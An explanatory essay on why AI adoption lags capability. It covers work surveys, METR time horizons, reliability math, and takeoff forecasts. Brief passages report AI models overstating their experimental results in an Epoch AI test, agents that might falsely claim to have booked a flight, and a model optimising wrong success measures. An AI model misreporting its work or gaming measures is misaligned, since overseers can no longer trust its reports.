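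Access to AI and spending on it have both grown fast. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, about twelve times what it was a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). Firms and consumers don't increase their spending this fast on something they find useless. Even so, four quarters of revenue at that level would equal only about 0.2% of annual US output.

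Use at work has grown more slowly. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports results from a national survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%. Over roughly the same period, the share of work hours in which people used it rose from 4.1% to 6.3%, and the share of hours they said it saved them rose from 1.6% to 2.2%.

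Based on these figures, the share of assisted hours will reach half of all work in about 35 years if it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points a year, or in about eight years if it keeps growing by the same percentage a year.

Surveys of firms also show wide but light use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses a US Census Bureau survey with about 117,000 responses, a response rate of around 10%. About 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function in the winter of 2025–26. Of those firms, 66% used it only to augment workers' tasks. Among firms that had replaced tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number.

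Large firms are adopting AI faster. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) charted the bureau's later data and found that AI use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October.

Workers may be ahead of their employers in adopting AI, as the AI Futures Project argues. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compared surveys from late 2025 in which about 18% of firms but 41% of workers used AI. Part of the difference is that large firms use AI more and employ many of the workers. When Bonney and colleagues weighted firms by employment, the adoption rate rose to 32%, according to the abstract of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. But they also found workers using AI in firms that had not formally adopted it.

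Effects on employment and productivity are still hard to find. When the Census Bureau asked firms in the winter of 2025–26 how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The answers were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI.

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three. These effects are small compared with what the AI Futures Project expects. However, executives may be poor judges of such a fast-changing technology, and they answered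 before the newest models appeared.

### Is unreliability the cause?

The best evidence on how often people let an agent work unchecked comes from developers, since none of these figures measures it. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners responsible for 86 agents in live or pilot use. In 68% of cases the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% of teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work. Developers named reliability as their top challenge. Many had given up some capability to make their agents easier to control, and some introduced them to their own staff first because mistakes there would do less harm.

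This directly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but the evidence has limits. Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, partly through their own professional networks, and warn against treating the percentages as estimates for all agents. They also studied only deployed agents, which excludes any that a company's lawyers rejected at the outset, so the study may understate legal and organisational obstacles.

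Anthropic's research on how people use its agents is consistent with these findings. Darwin AI's *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents?* reports that a person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the agents' actions, and that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible. Anthropic also found that agents worked with much less autonomy than capability tests suggested was possible, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. That could mean the agents are too unreliable to be left alone, or that users have not yet learned how far to trust them.

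Data on individual workers point to causes other than unreliability. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers which of their main tasks they used AI for. The task alone explained only about 11% of the variation in use, while the task and the worker together explained 44%. If people avoided AI mainly because it was bad at certain tasks, the task should have explained more of the variation.

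Experience seems to be part of the explanation. Among current users, those who were already using AI six months earlier applied it to 0.4 more tasks than newer users, out of an average of 4.7 tasks per worker. The difference may arise because enthusiasts started earlier, but two further tests by Bick and colleagues also suggested that people who learn to use AI for one purpose go on to use it for others.

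Bick and colleagues also compared actual AI use with the level expected from a standard estimate of how much AI could help in each occupation. About 30% of customer service representatives used AI, against an expected 61%. For medical secretaries, the figures were 17% and 61%. They suggest that limited technical skills, rigid procedures, compliance requirements and confidential data could all contribute to the shortfall.

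Some of these causes are hard to separate from unreliability even in principle. A hospital that keeps AI away from patient records to protect privacy would do the same with a perfect system. A hospital that fears being sued over a wrong answer is responding to unreliability, although in a survey it might give its reason as liability. Most of the use that economists have measured so far is augmentation, in which a worker can catch the mistakes. Slow growth in augmentation is mainly evidence about habits, skills and organisations, and much weaker evidence of how quickly firms would automate work if agents became dependable.

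## Why do forecasters of a fast takeoff think the gap will not hold AI back?

Some forecasters expect a fast takeoff, a rapid rise in AI capability over months or a few years once AI systems do most AI research. They generally accept that today's agents are unreliable, but doubt that this will matter for long. Reliability may trail capability by only a few years, and an unreliable agent can be useful in the meantime if its work is easy to check. AI companies may also automate their own research before most other firms trust agents with anything important.

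### Reliability a few years behind

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR hires skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. METR then runs each agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. Agents are usually several times faster than people, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours.

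In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours for 50% success and 1 hour 10 minutes for 80%. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

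When METR introduced the measure in 2025, the 50% horizon was doubling every seven months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that by April 2026, two forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated the doubling time at 4 and 4.5 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, although individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3.

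To get from a 50% horizon to a 99% horizon, one needs a model of how agents fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human time. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon, T₅₀, as its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. On a task of length t,

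success rate = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)

so the horizon for a success rate p is

Tₚ = T₅₀ × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

For p = 0.99, the ratio is 1/69. Since 69 is about 2^6.1, the 99% horizon reaches any given length 6.1 doublings after the 50% horizon does. If each doubling takes four months, the delay is about two years. Each further nine divides the horizon by ten, which adds 3.3 doublings, or 13 months. Rabanser and colleagues may be right that each nine is as hard as the last, but the nines could still arrive about a year apart.

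Ord has since abandoned the constant rate. In Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve with a parameter k. A k of 1 gives a constant failure rate, and a lower k gives a rate that falls as the task goes on. Every model had a k below 1, typically around 0.6, and k changed little as models improved. The ratio in the formula above then has to be raised to the power 1/k, which makes the delays longer:

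| Success rate | Delay with a constant failure rate | Delay with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6.1 doublings (2.0 years) | 10.2 doublings (3.4 years) |
| 99.9% | 9.4 doublings (3.1 years) | 15.7 doublings (5.2 years) |
| 99.999% | 16.1 doublings (5.4 years) | 26.8 doublings (8.9 years) |

The bottom row extrapolates far beyond the data. With k = 0.6, Opus 4.6 would have a 99.999% horizon of less than a thousandth of a second. Neither column fits even its 80% horizon well. METR's estimate is 1 hour 10 minutes, but a constant rate predicts nearly four hours and k = 0.6 predicts about 1 hour 50 minutes. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. That difference equals 4.3 doublings, or 17 months, and would reduce the 99% delay to about two years. Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish them,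 because it would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. It expects them to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, questions whether the failure rate falls during a task. If some tasks are harder than others, the average rate over all tasks can fall even when the rate on each task is constant or rising. This doesn't change the delays in the table, which depend only on the average, but it matters to a company deciding what to automate. METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Zhao also cites a calculation by Merlet Echavarría that the 50% horizon for one run is only about 2.3 times as long as the 50% horizon for succeeding on four runs out of four. At the current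 pace, agents would make up that difference in about five months.

Agents on METR's tasks thus behave more like agent B, which always fails on the same kind of request, than like agent A, which fails at random. If a company could recognise which tasks its agent always completes, it could automate those tasks years before the agent's average success rate reached 99%.

The two-year figure could be too short for other reasons. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, while most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to define. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. It expects horizons to differ between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude. If horizons in some field are ten times shorter but double equally fast, the field is only 13 months behind. Slower doubling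 would matter more. At the original seven months, the constant-rate delay to 99% is 3.6 years, and each further nine takes almost two years.

Doublings may not be equally hard either. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A step can also be harder when it is part of a longer task. Zhao gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, chains of simple arithmetic. It got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when the chain had 24 steps, but in only 72% when the chain had 48, mostly because the input was longer.

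Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who expects AI to transform the world quickly, thinks reliability might not have to improve one nine at a time (from 90% to 99% to 99.9%). In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 conversation with Narayanan, she suggested that agents lack one or two specific abilities, such as noticing and correcting their own mistakes and learning from few examples, and that reliability could improve all at once when these reach the human level. Narayanan replied that he considered a long delay most likely but "not logically required".

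### Checking instead of trusting

An agent that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 90% chance (1 − 0.95⁴⁵) of succeeding at least once in 45 independent attempts. The agent is useful despite its low success rate if a program can pick out a successful attempt.

Mathematics has a program, Lean, that checks every step of a formal proof. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. Its system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). Lean certified the proof, and human experts have also gone through it, according to Scott Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026). The proof is correct even if the system often fails on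 other problems.

The calculation with 45 attempts assumes that the agent has some chance of success on every task. But GPT-5 failed all six attempts on a third of the tasks, so retrying did not help there. The check must also be very accurate when the agent is rarely right. Suppose the agent is right 5% of the time and the check wrongly passes 1% of bad answers. Out of 10,000 attempts, 500 correct answers and 95 wrong ones pass, so 16% of the accepted answers are wrong. To get that down to 0.1%, the check could pass only about one bad answer in 19,000. It is easier to build a proof checker such as Lean with that reliability than to make a language model that reliable.

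Much other work, like buying a non-refundable ticket, has no comparable check. A hospital may learn whether a treatment was right only after the patient has recovered or died. Narayanan told Cotra that where agents work well depends in large part on how much harm their errors do. In his experience, tools that research a question and write a report were more useful than shopping agents, because a bad report does no harm until someone acts on it.

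Checking also takes a lot of time where quality is a matter of judgement. An expert who needs an hour to review each of 45 attempts will spend more than a working week on them. Newsroom America reported that, in METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Paid work may have more in common with these tasks than with proofs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for an employee.

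### Automating AI research first

A fast takeoff doesn't require travellers or hospitals to trust agents. The AI Futures Project argues that AI companies face little regulation, know how to use AI, and can adopt each new model immediately. If AI research then produced superintelligence, the companies could use it to overcome obstacles elsewhere, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Cotra worried in 2025 that companies would use AI almost exclusively for more AI research, and that the rest of the world would see little change until very late. In that case, slow adoption in other industries would be poor evidence that AI was developing slowly.

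AI research also suits unreliable agents better than most work does, because researchers can often test an idea by training a model and measuring the result, and a failed experiment mainly wastes time and computing power. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours making a training script run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Claude Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. These were about the best conditions for an unreliable tool, because a person was in charge and there was a clear measure of success.

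The strongest evidence for acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that AI capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before, though it would not be surprised if the true factor were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

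Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the researchers themselves must have become about ten times as productive. Overall progress comes from better methods and more computing power. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Better methods require labour and experiments. Cotra gives the two equal weight, so output grows with the square root of labour, and a speed-up of two to three times requires four to nine times the labour. She raises this to about ten because new ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about 12 times, which gives the estimate some support, but people can misjudge their own productivity, and a different weight for experiments would change the result a lot.

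Whether this leads to a takeoff depends on what happens as the remaining human work disappears. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects full automation of AI research much sooner, but is only moderately more confident than before that progress would then keep accelerating. He thinks the doubling rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would make extra labour useless, but the shortage could still become a serious obstacle later.

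Tests of full automation have gone less well. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. In October, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) described a test in which models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but had already been exposed to the method.

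METR's own evaluations are consistent with this. In June, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5 probably could not automate research projects of several weeks "fully and reliably", after seeing it misread subtle instructions and focus on the wrong measures of success. Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with a clear way to check the result, but METR (2026) still thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

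Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of how much AI speeds up its progress. In October it reported no significant speed-up, though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). In late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The October account is stronger evidence because it included measurements, but it could have been out of date within weeks if METR is right about the pace at Anthropic.

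These findings are consistent if AI has so far sped up research mostly by helping researchers rather than replacing them. Researchers choose the questions, notice when an agent has gone wrong, and discard bad results, so even an unreliable agent can make them much faster. The gap therefore doesn't prevent AI companies from speeding up their research. It becomes an obstacle again when a company wants to remove the researchers, because the agents' failures in the tests were largely failures of judgement, and research has no quick way to check judgement.

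Narayanan replied to Cotra that the effect on the rest of the world will be gradual "no matter what happens inside AI companies". He and Kapoor think that external obstacles, such as the need to learn from real use, will remain even if AI can redesign itself. They also acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does become able to redesign itself.

### Booking a flight by 2029

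In the 2025 conversation, Narayanan told Cotra that he would change his mind if, for example, an agent could reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. He would find this "super convincing" because he didn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long, and he had seen no sign that existing methods could achieve reliability just by using more computing power. Another example was broad deference to AI inside AI companies, with systems leading teams, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money. METR's doubling concerns the speed of research, and a company could reach it without deferring to AI in this way.

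Seven months later, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with three *AI 2027* authors. All five write that they would not be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website by the end of 2029. They have in mind worse failures than choosing an inconvenient time. The AI might book a flight to London by accident, which a travel agent would never do, or it might get lost on the website, fail to book anything and then claim that it had.

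*AI 2027* predicts that developers will probably fix such flaws within ten years, and plausibly within five. Narayanan and Kapoor think it will likely take much longer, and expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Both sides agree that AI will be useful sooner where a person can reasonably verify the work.

The forecasters have since changed their expectations sharply, and not always in the same direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later revised to 75%. By August the group preferred to forecast from how much AI speeds up programmers rather than from time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knows what time horizon would be enough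 to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite one would.

METR's assessment of Anthropic then led forecasters to predict much earlier dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive model had put the chance of reaching that level by November 2026 below 4%. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define such a researcher as AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

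The joint statement treated an AI system's failure to book a flight as unsurprising. The new forecast leaves much less room for that failure, because a system that could do all white-collar work could presumably book a flight. The forecast also rests heavily on one assessment whose main evidence is secret. Kapoor's response to METR's November tests suggests that he has not similarly changed his mind. According to Newsroom America, he welcomed the more open-ended tasks and said he was not surprised that models fell short on them.
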